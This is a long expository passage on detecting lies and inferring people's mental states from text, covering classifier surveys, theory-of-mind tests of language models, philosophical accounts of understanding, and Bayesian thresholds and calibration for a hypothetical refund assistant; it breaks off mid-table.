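The largest survey so far of programs that detect lies in text, by Loconte and colleagues, covers 289 reports from 25 years of research and combines the results of 3,653 classifiers. Their average accuracy was 74.4%, adjusted to an equal mix of truths and lies. This is 20 percentage points above Bond and DePaulo's average for people, but the two averages come from different collections of statements.

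Large language models, which researchers had mostly prompted rather than trained for the task, did about one percentage point worse than simple statistical classifiers. Smaller language models in the RoBERTa family did 3.5 points better than those classifiers. The literature search ended in March 2025, so the comparison excludes more recent models, but it suggests that training a model to detect lies matters more than its size.

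Loconte and colleagues think the accuracy of lie detection from text has a ceiling of 70% to 75%, because trained classifiers, content coding and demanding interviews all average about that. The agreement could be a coincidence, since each average mixes easy collections of statements with hard ones. They also blame much of the limit on the data. Only about one report in eight used statements anyone could verify, and most studied invented stories, although real liars often put a small lie inside a true account. They propose a large shared collection of lies on different subjects and in several languages, which might show whether the ceiling is real.

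### From one kind of lie to another

A trained classifier is useful to the shop only if what it learned also applies to the shop's customers. Fewer than a quarter of the classifiers in the survey were tested on a separate dataset, and their expected accuracy was 4.7 points lower in such tests than in tests within the original dataset. The drop was much larger in some earlier studies. For example, a classifier that could recognise lies about people's opinions did no better than guessing on lies about their intentions.

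Classifiers also do poorly when liars are much more or less common than truth-tellers. Loconte and colleagues estimate that when nine out of ten statements belong to the same class, the average classifier is right 83.6% of the time, compared with 90% for always choosing the more common class.

The Avalon detectors had a similar problem with games between people. Saad and colleagues had trained them on the tactics of generated players, and real players could use different ones.

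### Feelings that people try to hide

Researchers can also use the statements about friends to study concealed feelings. Eighty people each talked about one person they liked and one they disliked, and described each of them both truthfully and falsely. To lie, they had to express warmth they did not feel or hide warmth they did feel. People who watched the videos could tell which statements were honest only 51.8% of the time.

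In a blog post that has not been peer reviewed, philosophybear describes a classifier that did much better from the transcripts alone. It reads the activations of Ministral-3-8B, a small model trained only to predict text, much as the probes for age and education did. The blogger trained one version on positive statements and another on negative ones, and tested both only on people who were not in their training data. They classified about 75% of single statements correctly. Given two statements with the same tone by the same person, they picked out the lie in 87% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far larger model, got 69% of the pairs right when asked directly.

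Much of the evidence of lying was in the wording. A classifier that used only word frequencies correctly classified 67% of single statements and 77% of pairs. By Garg's measure, using the activations closed about 23% of the gap between these scores and perfect accuracy for single statements, and 46% for pairs.

The classifier did significantly worse than guessing when it was trained on positive statements and tested on negative ones, or the other way round, so it does not seem to detect lying as such. The blogger's explanation is that real feelings show through the false ones. Someone pretending to like a person sounds a little less warm than someone who means it, and someone pretending to dislike a person sounds a little less cold. Lies therefore tend to be the cooler of the positive statements but the warmer of the negative ones, so a classifier that has learned "cooler means lying" from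 positive statements gets negative ones backwards.

A detector of hidden liking would be of little help with refunds, because our customer is lying about a kettle rather than a feeling. It could still be useful to anyone who wants to know how people really feel about an employer or a government, and dangerous in their hands. The blogger raised the score for pairs to 94% by adding two more statements from the same speaker, one known to be true and one known to be false, but treats that figure as provisional. An interrogator might be able to collect such statements. The method was right about 73 of 79 pairs from white speakers and 66 of 80 from black speakers. That difference could be due to chance, but with so few speakers, we can't rule out that the method works better for some groups than for others.

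Distress that patients hide from a doctor is harder to detect, and none of these experiments included such patients. Researchers had asked the speakers to lie, and the speakers talked at some length about somebody else. A patient who wants to go home may say only that she is sleeping better, which gives a classifier few words to analyse and nothing to compare them with. She may also have practised the answer on her family. Sofroniew and colleagues trained their probe for hidden emotions on dialogues written by a language model, so it is little help here.

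To test whether a model can detect distress that a patient denies, researchers would also need evidence of how she felt that doesn't depend on her denial or on the judgment of a doctor who believed it. For example, she might tell a friend that evening, or admit it to the same doctor a month later.

People also lie to assistants about why they want help, and the results for lies about friends, hotels and cheating do not show how often an assistant would notice these lies.

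## The difference between predicting a mind and understanding it

The classifier that learned to spot false praise got false criticism backwards. Someone who knew that real feelings tend to show through false ones might have got both right.

The classifier predicted lies, but whether it also understood liars depends on what understanding adds to prediction, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about that. Some think understanding a person is just predicting her reliably, while others think it requires a model of how her beliefs and desires cause her actions, an ability to re-enact her thinking, or a relationship with her.

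### Reliable prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called one way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. You treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act sensibly on them. An inverse planner works backwards, from actions to beliefs and wants. Dennett held that to have beliefs is to be something whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail. If he is right, an observer who can predict a person this well has nothing more to learn about what that person believes.

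Everyday practice supports this view. We stop believing a woman who says she understands her brother if his behaviour keeps surprising her, but if he never surprises her, it is hard to say what she fails to understand about him.

Dennett thought it was possible to predict what someone will do without fully understanding it. He imagined Martians who know so much physics that they can predict a stockbroker's movements from the particles in his body. They foresee exactly how his fingers will move when he orders some shares. But they may not notice that he could have placed the same order in many other ways, with the same effect on the market. They would then miss a real pattern that is obvious to anyone who thinks of him as wanting the shares.

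The main objection is that an observer could predict well without understanding. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up what to say. It would pass any test of that length, but Block thought it had no intelligence. An observer built the same way could predict a person perfectly without any idea why she acts as she does. A defender of Dennett can reply that such a table would be impossibly large, so any real observer that predicts well in new situations must have found some of the patterns in people's behavior.

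On this account, the refund assistant was deceived because it predicted too little of the customer's behaviour. It foresaw that she would accept the money, but not that she would keep using the kettle she had claimed was broken. Her belief that the kettle works eventually affects what she does, so an observer that could predict all her behaviour would not have been fooled. This is little help to the shop, which has to decide about the refund before she uses the kettle again.

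### A model fitted to ten million choices

The dispute over prediction has become more practical since Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, presented a single model that predicts people's choices in many different psychology experiments. They built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on people's choices. According to *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026), the data covered over 10 million choices from more than 160 experiments, and Centaur often predicts better than models psychologists designed for a particular kind of task.

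Binz and colleagues called Centaur a foundation model of human cognition. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) reject that description in *Not Even Wrong*, arguing that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". A theory of cognition should explain how a person gets from what she sees to what she chooses, for instance what she remembers and how she weighs it, but Centaur predicts only the choice. Orr and colleagues add that Binz and colleagues originally claimed to have the first truly unified model of human cognition, and toned this down when the paper appeared in a journal in 2025.

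*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) confirms that Centaur predicts human choices very well, but finds that Llama Maverick, a general-purpose model, comes close. The paper compares how much probability each model gave to the choices people made. The difference was small and not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.095), although that does not prove that the models are equally good. The paper also points out that Centaur was trained to match human choices, so the match is unsurprising. It uses the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring from similar behaviour that the underlying computations are similar.

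Binz and colleagues can reasonably point to their finding that Centaur still predicted people's choices when they changed a task's cover story or structure, which should be difficult for a model that had only memorised old experiments. A good predictor is also useful to theorists who want explanations. If Centaur correctly predicts choices that a psychologist's theory gets wrong, the theory must be leaving out some regularity. But neither point shows that Centaur reaches its predictions the way people reach their choices, and the critics are right that accuracy alone can't show it.

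### A model of causes

According to theory-theory, which the psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman defended in 1992, people understand one another by using an informal theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions. Children build this theory and revise it when it fails, somewhat as scientists do.

The difference between such a theory and a learned regularity is easy to miss in the standard tests. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that someone could predict where Sally will look for her marble without attributing any belief to her, by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. The paper calls this prediction associative, and reserves "causal" for an observer that understands mental states as causes of behaviour. Suppose a friend phones Sally and tells her the marble is now in the box. The rule still predicts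 that she will look in the basket, where she last saw it, but an observer that knows her belief has changed will expect her to look in the box.

A model can predict well and still lack this kind of knowledge. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from outside psychology, in which researchers trained models on taxi rides in Manhattan. On the taxis' usual routes, the models could predict the next turn almost perfectly without an accurate map of the streets. They did much worse when the researchers introduced unlikely but valid detours, and a street map reconstructed from their predictions was full of impossible streets.

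Suppose the shop suddenly changes its customers' incentives by offering free repairs for broken kettles instead of refunds. Its records contain no conversations about repairs, so an observer that relies on past patterns may expect customers who used to accept refunds to accept repairs too. An observer with a causal model can work out that a customer with a broken kettle will probably accept a repair, because she wants a kettle that works. Our customer already has a working kettle, so she will probably lose interest or say that she can't wait for a repair.

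With a causal model, the shop can therefore work out which change would help it tell the two customers apart, just as the one-way gate helped the observer in the square. Until it makes that change, the shop can understand why each of them might send the same message but still not know who sent this one. A customer with a causal model of the assistant can also prepare for the new policy, for example by claiming the kettle has already gone to the dump.

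### Two worlds with the same logic

If an observer has one theory of how minds work, it should use the same principles whether a situation involves fruit or films. It should also be able to use them both to predict a person's action from her beliefs and desires and to infer her beliefs and desires from her action. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o does both.

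In Muchovej and colleagues' first world, Jason stands beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, which may be wrong. He likes at least one of the two fruits. The researchers gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and desires, asked which container Jason would open, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer.

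The basket is further away than the box, so it makes sense for Jason to open the box unless he thinks it holds only a fruit he dislikes. GPT-4o's answers agreed best with a set of rules that combined his beliefs, his desires and the effort of walking. They agreed less well with a rule that always chose the box, even though the combined rules also chose the box in 85% of cases. Judging by this test alone, GPT-4o seemed to reason about Jason much as people would.

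The second world is a foreign film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours. The character has beliefs about whether each is an action film, a romance or both, and likes at least one of these genres. Every combination corresponds to one in the first world, with the early film in place of the box and the late film in place of the basket. An observer with a single theory should therefore give matching answers. The table shows how well GPT-4o's answers in one world predicted its answers in the other, where 1 is a perfect match.

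| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between worlds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The action, from beliefs and desires | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Beliefs, from the action and desires | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Desires, from the action and beliefs | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires together, from the action | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

Only GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs carried over well from one topic to another. Its conclusions about someone's taste in fruit barely predicted its conclusions about someone's taste in films, even when the evidence was equivalent.

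The two worlds may be less alike than they look. Waiting an hour and a half for a film is a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps, so an observer with a consistent theory might expect people to settle for the early film more often than for the nearby box. Muchovej and colleagues avoided using human answers as the standard, and they don't report how well people's answers correlate between the two worlds. Some of the mismatch could therefore be reasonable.

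That explanation can't account for the results of their last test, which compared GPT-4o's answers within each world. The researchers applied Bayes' rule to its predictions of actions to calculate which beliefs and desires it should infer from an action, then compared these with what it inferred when asked directly. They also tried a more lenient test, since GPT-4o might not reason by Bayes' rule. Suppose Jason walks to the basket, and GPT-4o infers that he dislikes apples and thinks the box holds only apples. If the researchers then describe a Jason with that belief and desire, GPT-4o should predict that he will go to the basket. Any causal model should pass this test, even one that is wrong about people. GPT-4o fell short of both standards in both worlds.

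Muchovej and colleagues conclude that the system's predictions of people's actions are unrelated to its inferences about their mental states. Imperfect agreement between the two would not by itself show that they are unrelated, but it does count against the system using a single model for both. Such inconsistency would be a serious problem for the refund assistant. It might infer from a customer's messages that she wants money rather than a kettle, and then fail to predict that she will refuse a repair.

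The study tested only a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Muchovej and colleagues expect other language models to do similarly, but nobody appears to have repeated the test on a newer one. There is some evidence that newer models are more consistent in a related task. In a study from *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models gave probabilities for which container a character with a false belief thought an object was in. GPT-5 put nearly 100% on the right container in every condition, while GPT-4o put 43% on it in one condition and about 77% in another. But beliefs were already what GPT-4o handled best in the two worlds, and the newer study did not test whether GPT-5's predictions fit its inferences.

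### Inferring a state without using it

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) shows a simpler kind of inconsistency, using 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions. For Mary's story, they are: Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? If she paid, was that reasonable? Someone who knows that Mary is unaware of the mould should find the other two questions easy.

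The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21 models in the paper's revised version. Random guesses would be right half the time.

| Model | What the character knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

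The scores for judgment are often far below guessing because these models usually judged the character as if she knew what they knew. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and alert animal control. When Gu and colleagues told it to think step by step, it reasoned at length about how dangerous the snake was but never considered whether the neighbour knew about it, and gave the same wrong answer.

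A reminder helped much more. When the prompt included the model's own earlier answer about what the character knew, GPT-4o's score for predicting behaviour rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%. *Applying theory of mind* (Gu, 2024), a post about the project, reports that a reminder combined with a specially written reasoning prompt raised GPT-4o to 93.5% for behaviour and 94.7% for judgment. GPT-4o could therefore use the information, but often did not without a reminder.

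GPT-5 came out in 2025, and nobody appears to have published SimpleToM scores for the leading models of 2026. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports the most recent results, which are for three smaller open models. Llama 3.1 8B was right about what characters knew 99.4% of the time and about what they would do 28.9% of the time. Gu and colleagues had found 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model. Part of the discrepancy may be due to a difference in scoring, since Saxena and colleagues used whichever listed answer the model assigned the higher probability. Both studies found a large gap, but its exact size is uncertain.

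Saxena and colleagues also tested whether the models were unable to apply what they knew or were able to but didn't. A reminder raised Llama's score for predicting behaviour to 63.2%, and a little temporary training on a related question with its answer raised it to 69.7%, so Llama had much of the ability but hadn't been using it. When they put the answered question in the prompt instead, Llama got better at predicting behaviour (66.0%) but worse at judging it, falling from 26.2% to 14.0%, so it had not learned to take people's knowledge into account in general. The gap between identifying mental states and applying them was much smaller in another set of stories, and in one test of beliefs that change over time, one model was better at applying them.

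*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) explains why standard tests can miss this problem. Using theory of mind takes two steps: deciding that another person's mental state matters, and then reasoning about it correctly. A question about what Sally thinks lets the model skip the first step. But a customer who asks for a refund does not mention that her intentions might matter, and an observer that doesn't consider them may miss malicious intent even if it could have reasoned about it well.

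A reminder would help the refund assistant less than it helped with Mary's crisps. Mary's story includes the fact that the crisps are mouldy, but the assistant has no text that establishes whether the kettle works. Reminding it that customers can lie might only make it more suspicious of everyone, as a hint in the prompt did to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the hotel reviews.

### Predicting an opponent and still losing

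Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe a similar gap in games. They call the ability to predict what others will do literal theory of mind, and the ability to respond well to it functional theory of mind. They measure the first by how often predictions are right, and the second by regret, which is how much more a player could have won against the same partner:

regret = sum over all rounds of (best possible reward − reward received)

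Riemer and colleagues' simplest test is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always plays the same move. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player who always wins has no regret, and one who plays all three moves equally often has an average regret of 1 per round. The researchers also calculated what each model's regret would have been if it had acted on its predictions.

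| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had used its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program that learns from past rounds | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 correctly predicted that its partner would play rock again, but then played rock, paper and scissors about equally often. That is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent, but a very poor one when the opponent's moves are predictable. Telling a newer model, Llama 3 70B, its partner's next move did not fully solve the problem, since it still did worse than the simple program.

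The smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, played almost perfectly against a partner that repeated one move, but often gave wrong answers when asked to predict that partner. Good play therefore doesn't guarantee good predictions either. The model's regret rose to 0.91 when its partner reacted to its moves.

These models are old, and current ones can easily repeat a winning move. An opponent that learns is a harder problem. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on a game of hide-and-seek in which the seeker wins by choosing the same of two options as the hider. The opponents were programs that form beliefs about the other player and update them by known rules, so the researchers knew exactly what each opponent believed at all times.

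When Xie and colleagues told GPT-5.4 what its opponent believed, it identified the best move in 96.3% of 54 decisions, compared with 66.7% without that information. It could also follow the opponents' rules almost perfectly when given them. But it was poor at working out an opponent's beliefs from the history of play. Its average squared error was 0.027, whereas always answering "50%" would have given an error of 0.013. Asking it to report the opponent's belief before predicting the next move did not clearly improve its predictions.

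GPT-5.4 had less trouble using a belief than inferring it, while the models that read about Mary inferred her belief but failed to use it. The results probably differ because an opponent's changing belief is harder to infer than Mary's ignorance, which is obvious from the story. A deceiver's beliefs are usually hard to infer too, because deceivers try to hide them.

Models that can report a partner's beliefs may still fail to act on them. *ToMAS* (2026) cites work in which leading models reported these beliefs but scored 0% on the hardest tests of using them in household tasks. More reasoning does not reliably help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models generally did no better than ordinary ones on theory-of-mind tasks, and that some scored lower when made to reason for longer.

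Van Duijn and colleagues discuss three explanations for why a model might know what someone believes but not act on it. It may lack the ability, it may have the ability but use it only when a situation looks like a theory-of-mind problem, or its representation of the belief may not be connected to how it chooses actions. Reminders help, which favours the second explanation. The researchers suggest changing a model's internal representation of a partner's belief during a cooperative game to see whether its moves change too, but they know of nobody who has done this.

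### Re-enacting another person's thinking

The philosopher Jane Heal pointed out a difficulty with theory-theory. To predict what someone will conclude from her beliefs, a theory would have to include which facts are relevant to which questions in every subject people think about. Nobody has such a theory. But to predict what a chess player will think of a position, you can look at the board and think about it yourself.

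This is the central idea of simulation theory, which Heal and Robert Gordon proposed separately in 1986. Its supporters disagree about how simulation works. In Alvin Goldman's account, you pretend to have the other person's beliefs and desires, let your own mind reach a decision, and attribute that decision to her, so you first have to recognise your own mental states. Gordon thought this was unnecessary, because you can imagine being her and look at the world from her position instead of examining yourself. Karsten Stueber argues that re-enacting someone's thoughts is the only way to grasp her reasons as reasons, meaning considerations that could make an action seem sensible. A theory might tell you that grief makes people keep old coats, but you understand why a widow keeps her husband's coat when you can see why keeping it would seem right to her.

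The main objection to simulation theory, which holds that we predict other people by simulating them in our own minds, is that people often act in ways that others can't reproduce in imagination. In an experiment by Ellen Langer, people who had chosen their own lottery ticket asked for more than four times as much to sell it as people who had been handed one. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols argued that those who hear about this experiment tend not to expect the result. If they predicted it by simulating the situation, they should arrive at the same odd choice. A supporter of the theory can answer that these people imagined the situation badly, but this makes the theory harder to test.

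Simulation can help detect deception, because an honest shop assistant can ask herself what she would write if she wanted a refund for a kettle that worked. But people who simulate others use their own minds as the model. Someone who would never cheat a shop may find it hard to imagine wanting to, and will tend to attribute her own motives to other people. A swindler may likewise attribute dishonest motives to honest customers.

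It is unclear whether a language model could simulate anyone. Van Duijn and colleagues find this hard to imagine, because simulation seems to require a body and emotions of one's own. But they also see a parallel, since a language model often writes as a character and produces what that character would be likely to say. Theory-theory is no easier to apply. A model may have learned a theory of mind from stories such as Little Red Riding Hood, whose plot depends on a girl's false belief about who is in her grandmother's bed, but nobody has worked out how.

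### Whether a machine can empathise

Some versions of simulation theory hold that understanding a state depends on having felt it. Goldman drew on cases of brain damage in which people who no longer felt disgust or fear normally also had trouble recognising it in faces. If recognising fear requires being able to feel it, a system that feels nothing could at best imitate recognition. But one woman who could not recognise fear did so normally when Ralph Adolphs and colleagues told her to look at people's eyes. This weakens the evidence, because it suggests that she had been missing information rather than a feeling.

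Part of the dispute over machine empathy is about what "empathy" means. Psychologists often separate cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling something in response. Language models do well on some tests of cognitive empathy, such as judging storytellers' emotions from transcripts. There is no good evidence that they have affective empathy, even though emotion vectors influence Claude's behaviour.

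Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argued in 2021 that emotional empathy is essential in medicine. A doctor who is moved by a patient's fear notices and attends to what matters to the patient, and they think a machine without feelings can't do this. Anat Perry has argued that empathy matters to people partly because the person offering it gives something up, as when a friend spends an hour listening that they could have spent on something else, which is not true of a chatbot. By contrast, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues argued in 2023 that people can benefit from empathic words whatever produced them, and that machines don't get tired or favour people like themselves, as humans do.

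These positions are more compatible than they seem, because Inzlicht and colleagues mostly ask whether the words help, while Perry asks what they mean to the person who receives them. On the narrower question of how well a machine can know what someone feels, machines have scored high on existing tests without having feelings. Their lack of feeling may matter more for unusual feelings that few people have written about.

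A machine without feelings can still be deceived. A customer hoping for sympathy might falsely say that she bought a kettle for her sick mother. The machine would feel no sympathy, but it may respond generously because it has learned from millions of conversations that people do.

### Standing in a relationship

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), an essay on moral responsibility, P. F. Strawson contrasted two attitudes that people take towards one another. In ordinary relationships, we respond to other people's goodwill or lack of it with gratitude, resentment or hurt. We can also take an "objective attitude" and see someone as a case to manage, treat or train. Later philosophers and psychologists developed second-person accounts of understanding, according to which people get to know one another's minds mainly by dealing with each other rather than by observing.

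One argument for such accounts is that a mind is not always settled before a conversation begins. A woman may be unsure whether she is angry with her sister until a friend asks her. The question helps her make up her mind, and she may answer only because she trusts the friend. An observer who recorded every word from behind a one-way mirror would have played no part in this.

But people also understand others they have no relationship with. A biographer may understand a dead politician better than his friends did, partly because she has read letters he hid from them and has no loyalty to him. Strawson himself accepted that we sometimes take an objective attitude towards ordinary adults, for example out of curiosity or to escape the strain of involvement. This attitude may be cold, but it can lead to accurate conclusions.

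On a relational account, the customer asked the assistant to take her word as well as sending it a misleading signal, and a person who had trusted her would feel wronged on finding out. The assistant can flag her account, but it is doubtful that it can resent what she did, or that she feels she has betrayed anybody. She may be less willing to lie to a shopkeeper who has known her for years, because she will have to face him again. This protects him whether or not he is any better than the assistant at reading her.

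Even close friends and married couples did poorly at guessing each other's thoughts in Ickes's procedure. Closeness can also make lies harder to notice. In 1986 Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks found that people who were closer to their partners were more confident that they could tell when their partners were lying. More confident people also tended to believe their partners more, and so missed more lies.

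A man may hide gambling debts from his wife for years partly because they understand each other. She has long known him to be careful with money, so she may assume that a missing sum was a loan to his brother. He knows which bills she opens and what she would find strange.

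## How far to trust a predicted mental state

The gambler's wife trusted her husband without estimating how likely he was to be hiding something. But a shop that uses a machine to judge its customers needs such an estimate, because it has to decide what to do about each one.

### From a verdict to a probability

Suppose the refund assistant flags a customer as lying. It catches 70% of liars and clears 70% of honest people, so the manager may conclude that there is a 70% chance she is lying. But 70% is the share of liars that the assistant flags, and the manager needs the share of flagged customers who are liars. Among the shop's 1,000 customers, 5% of whom lie, the assistant flags 35 liars and 285 honest people. Bayes' rule gives the same result without the head count:

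P(lying | flagged) = (0.7 × 0.05) ÷ (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 0.11

The flag raises the probability that she is lying from 5% to 11%, so it is somewhat informative, but about eight in nine flagged customers are honest. If the assistant clears a customer, the probability falls to about 2%.

The probability that a flagged customer is lying depends heavily on the base rate. If half of all customers lied, as in many laboratory experiments, the same flag would mean a 70% chance of lying. Few shops know their base rate precisely. If a shop can only estimate that between 2% and 10% of its customers lie, the chance that a flagged customer is lying is between about 5% and 21%.

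### When a probability is high enough to act

If p is the probability that the customer is lying, accusing her is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and letting the matter go is a mistake with probability p. Each mistake has a cost, so on average:

cost of accusing = (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

cost of letting it go = p × C(miss)

Accusing her is the cheaper choice when the first is smaller than the second, which happens when:

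p > C(false alarm) ÷ [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

The threshold depends on what action the shop is considering. Suppose a false accusation does four times as much harm as a missed lie, while needlessly questioning an honest customer does a tenth as much.

| Response | Cost if she is honest (a miss costs 1) | Threshold | Justified at 11%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuse her | 4 | 80% | No |
| Ask a follow-up question | 0.1 | 9% | Yes |

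To get from 11% to 80%, the shop would need further evidence about 33 times as common among flagged liars as among flagged honest customers. An advertisement offering the kettle "in perfect working order" might be strong enough, but another message in a suspicious tone would not be.

The 9% threshold holds only if the question always exposes a liar. If it exposes only half of them, asking prevents half as many losses and the threshold rises to about 17%, so 11% is no longer enough. A shop that wants to question people on weak suspicion needs good questions, such as ones whose answers it can check.

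People will also disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is. The manager may count only lost refunds and lost business, while an honest customer would count the humiliation. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one escape, the threshold is 91%.

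A language model may not apply such a threshold even when it is told the penalty for a wrong answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or decline exam questions. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost λ points, and declining earned nothing. A model should then answer only if its confidence is at least λ ÷ (1 + λ), which is 80% when λ is 4. Varying λ from 0.1 to 100 hardly changed how often the models declined. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding also made almost no difference.

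On a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of 67% when the penalty for a wrong answer was 10 or more, although answering is only worthwhile at such penalties with at least 91% confidence. Its average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, was −0.54. When Wang and colleagues applied the threshold to the model's stated confidence, the score improved to −0.09. This suggests that a shop should get a probability from the assistant and apply the threshold itself, though exam questions are very different from customers' beliefs.

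### Calibration and the Brier score

A threshold is useful only if the probabilities are about right. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its predictions come true. If the assistant is calibrated and gives each of 320 customers an 11% chance of lying, about 35 of them should be lying.

Calibration is not enough, because an assistant that gave every customer a 5% chance of lying would be perfectly calibrated and could not tell any of them apart. The Brier score takes both qualities into account:

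Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the customer was lying and 0 if not. A perfect score is 0, and higher scores are worse. The table compares three ways of assigning probabilities to the shop's 1,000 customers. The last two rows use the same detector and flag the same customers.

| Predictor | Probability if flagged | Probability if cleared | Brier score |
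|---|---|---|---|
| Treats everyone alike | 5% | 5% | 0.048 |
| Detector, calibrated | 11% | 2% | 0.046 |
| Detector, overconfident | 70% | 2% | 0.157 |

The calibrated detector is only slightly better than treating everyone alike, since it provides little information about each person. The overconfident detector is more than three times worse than either, only because of the probability it assigns when it flags someone.

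A calibrated predictor still has a score above zero because some outcomes remain uncertain. Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, separate this uncertainty from the forecaster's own error:

expected Brier score = variance of the outcome + average of (stated probability − true probability)²

The forecaster can reduce only the second part, and does best by stating the true probability. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well language models judge their own answers, therefore calls the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its actual confidence. The test also counts a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would inflate the scores of models that decline the hardest questions. A lie detector that returns "unclear" in every difficult case would benefit in the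 same way if those cases were left out of its score.

### How well models judge their own readings

Language models tend to be overconfident, but not on every task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models reported an average of 88% confidence in their preferred answers. They were overconfident on logical reasoning but underconfident on the easiest version of another task, where they reported 80.5% confidence and were right 92% of the time. Their confidence changed too little with the difficulty of the question, though reasoning models' confidence tracked their accuracy more closely.

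Most such tests use questions with one correct answer. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) warns that their results transfer imperfectly to social measurements, where the labels depend partly on judgment.

*Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (Kotaprolu, Maharaj and colleagues, 2026) tested small and medium-sized open models on 4,731 short scenes, asking whether the main character felt each of eight emotions. One measure of confidence was the probability the model assigned to its "yes" or "no". This averaged between 92% and 99.8% depending on the model, but only 71% to 84% of the answers were right.

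The second measure was the model's own rating of its confidence from 1 to 5, which sometimes erred in the opposite direction. Llama 3.1 8B's ratings averaged 0.47 when converted to a scale from 0 to 1, but it was right 84% of the time. Part of that gap may come from the conversion, because the instructions defined a rating of 3 as typical cues without strong evidence, which doesn't correspond to a particular probability. Still, a shop could judge the model much too sure or too hesitant depending on which measure it used.

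GPT-4o wrote the scenes in this test, and three annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other, supplied the right answers. If a model is calibrated to those answers, its confidence matches how often it agrees with annotators about fictional people. The model could be much less reliable about what a real person feels.

Sicilia and Alikhani came closer to measuring real mental states by using conversations whose participants had reported their own feelings. They asked eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, to estimate how certain a speaker was of something, such as whether she liked the stranger she was talking to. This is harder than saying whether she liked him, since she may be unsure herself. The raw estimates were useless, but after being rescaled using 100 examples, they explained up to about 7% of the variation in speakers' certainty. People's estimates for conversations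 between strangers also needed rescaling, and then explained only 2.7%.

The models did worse on negotiations than on conversations with a booking service. Sicilia and Alikhani suggest that negotiators hide their aims to get a better deal, while someone booking a hotel wants the other side to know hers. The gap may also reflect how satisfaction was measured, because outside annotators rated the satisfaction of people making bookings, while negotiators rated their own.

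In *WOLF* (2025), Agarwal, Rana and colleagues asked language models playing the party game Werewolf to rate how likely each statement was to be deceptive. The average rating was 53% for statements by werewolves, who have to hide their identity, and 61% for statements by the doctor, who is on the villagers' side. These figures are rough because the paper gives conflicting totals for the number of statements. The doctor also described many of its own statements as deceptive, perhaps because it has to conceal its role, so high suspicion of those statements may be correct even though the doctor is not a werewolf.

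### When people gain by misleading the predictor

All these figures describe a model's accuracy on a particular set of people. A model that is well calibrated for one population can lose that calibration when the population changes. This is especially likely if its predictions start to determine who gets money.

Suppose the shop calibrates its assistant on last year's customers, who did not know it was judging them. This year liars learn which messages it flags and stop sending them, so the assistant catches only 20% of liars instead of 70%. Honest customers write as before, and the assistant still flags 30% of them.

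| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
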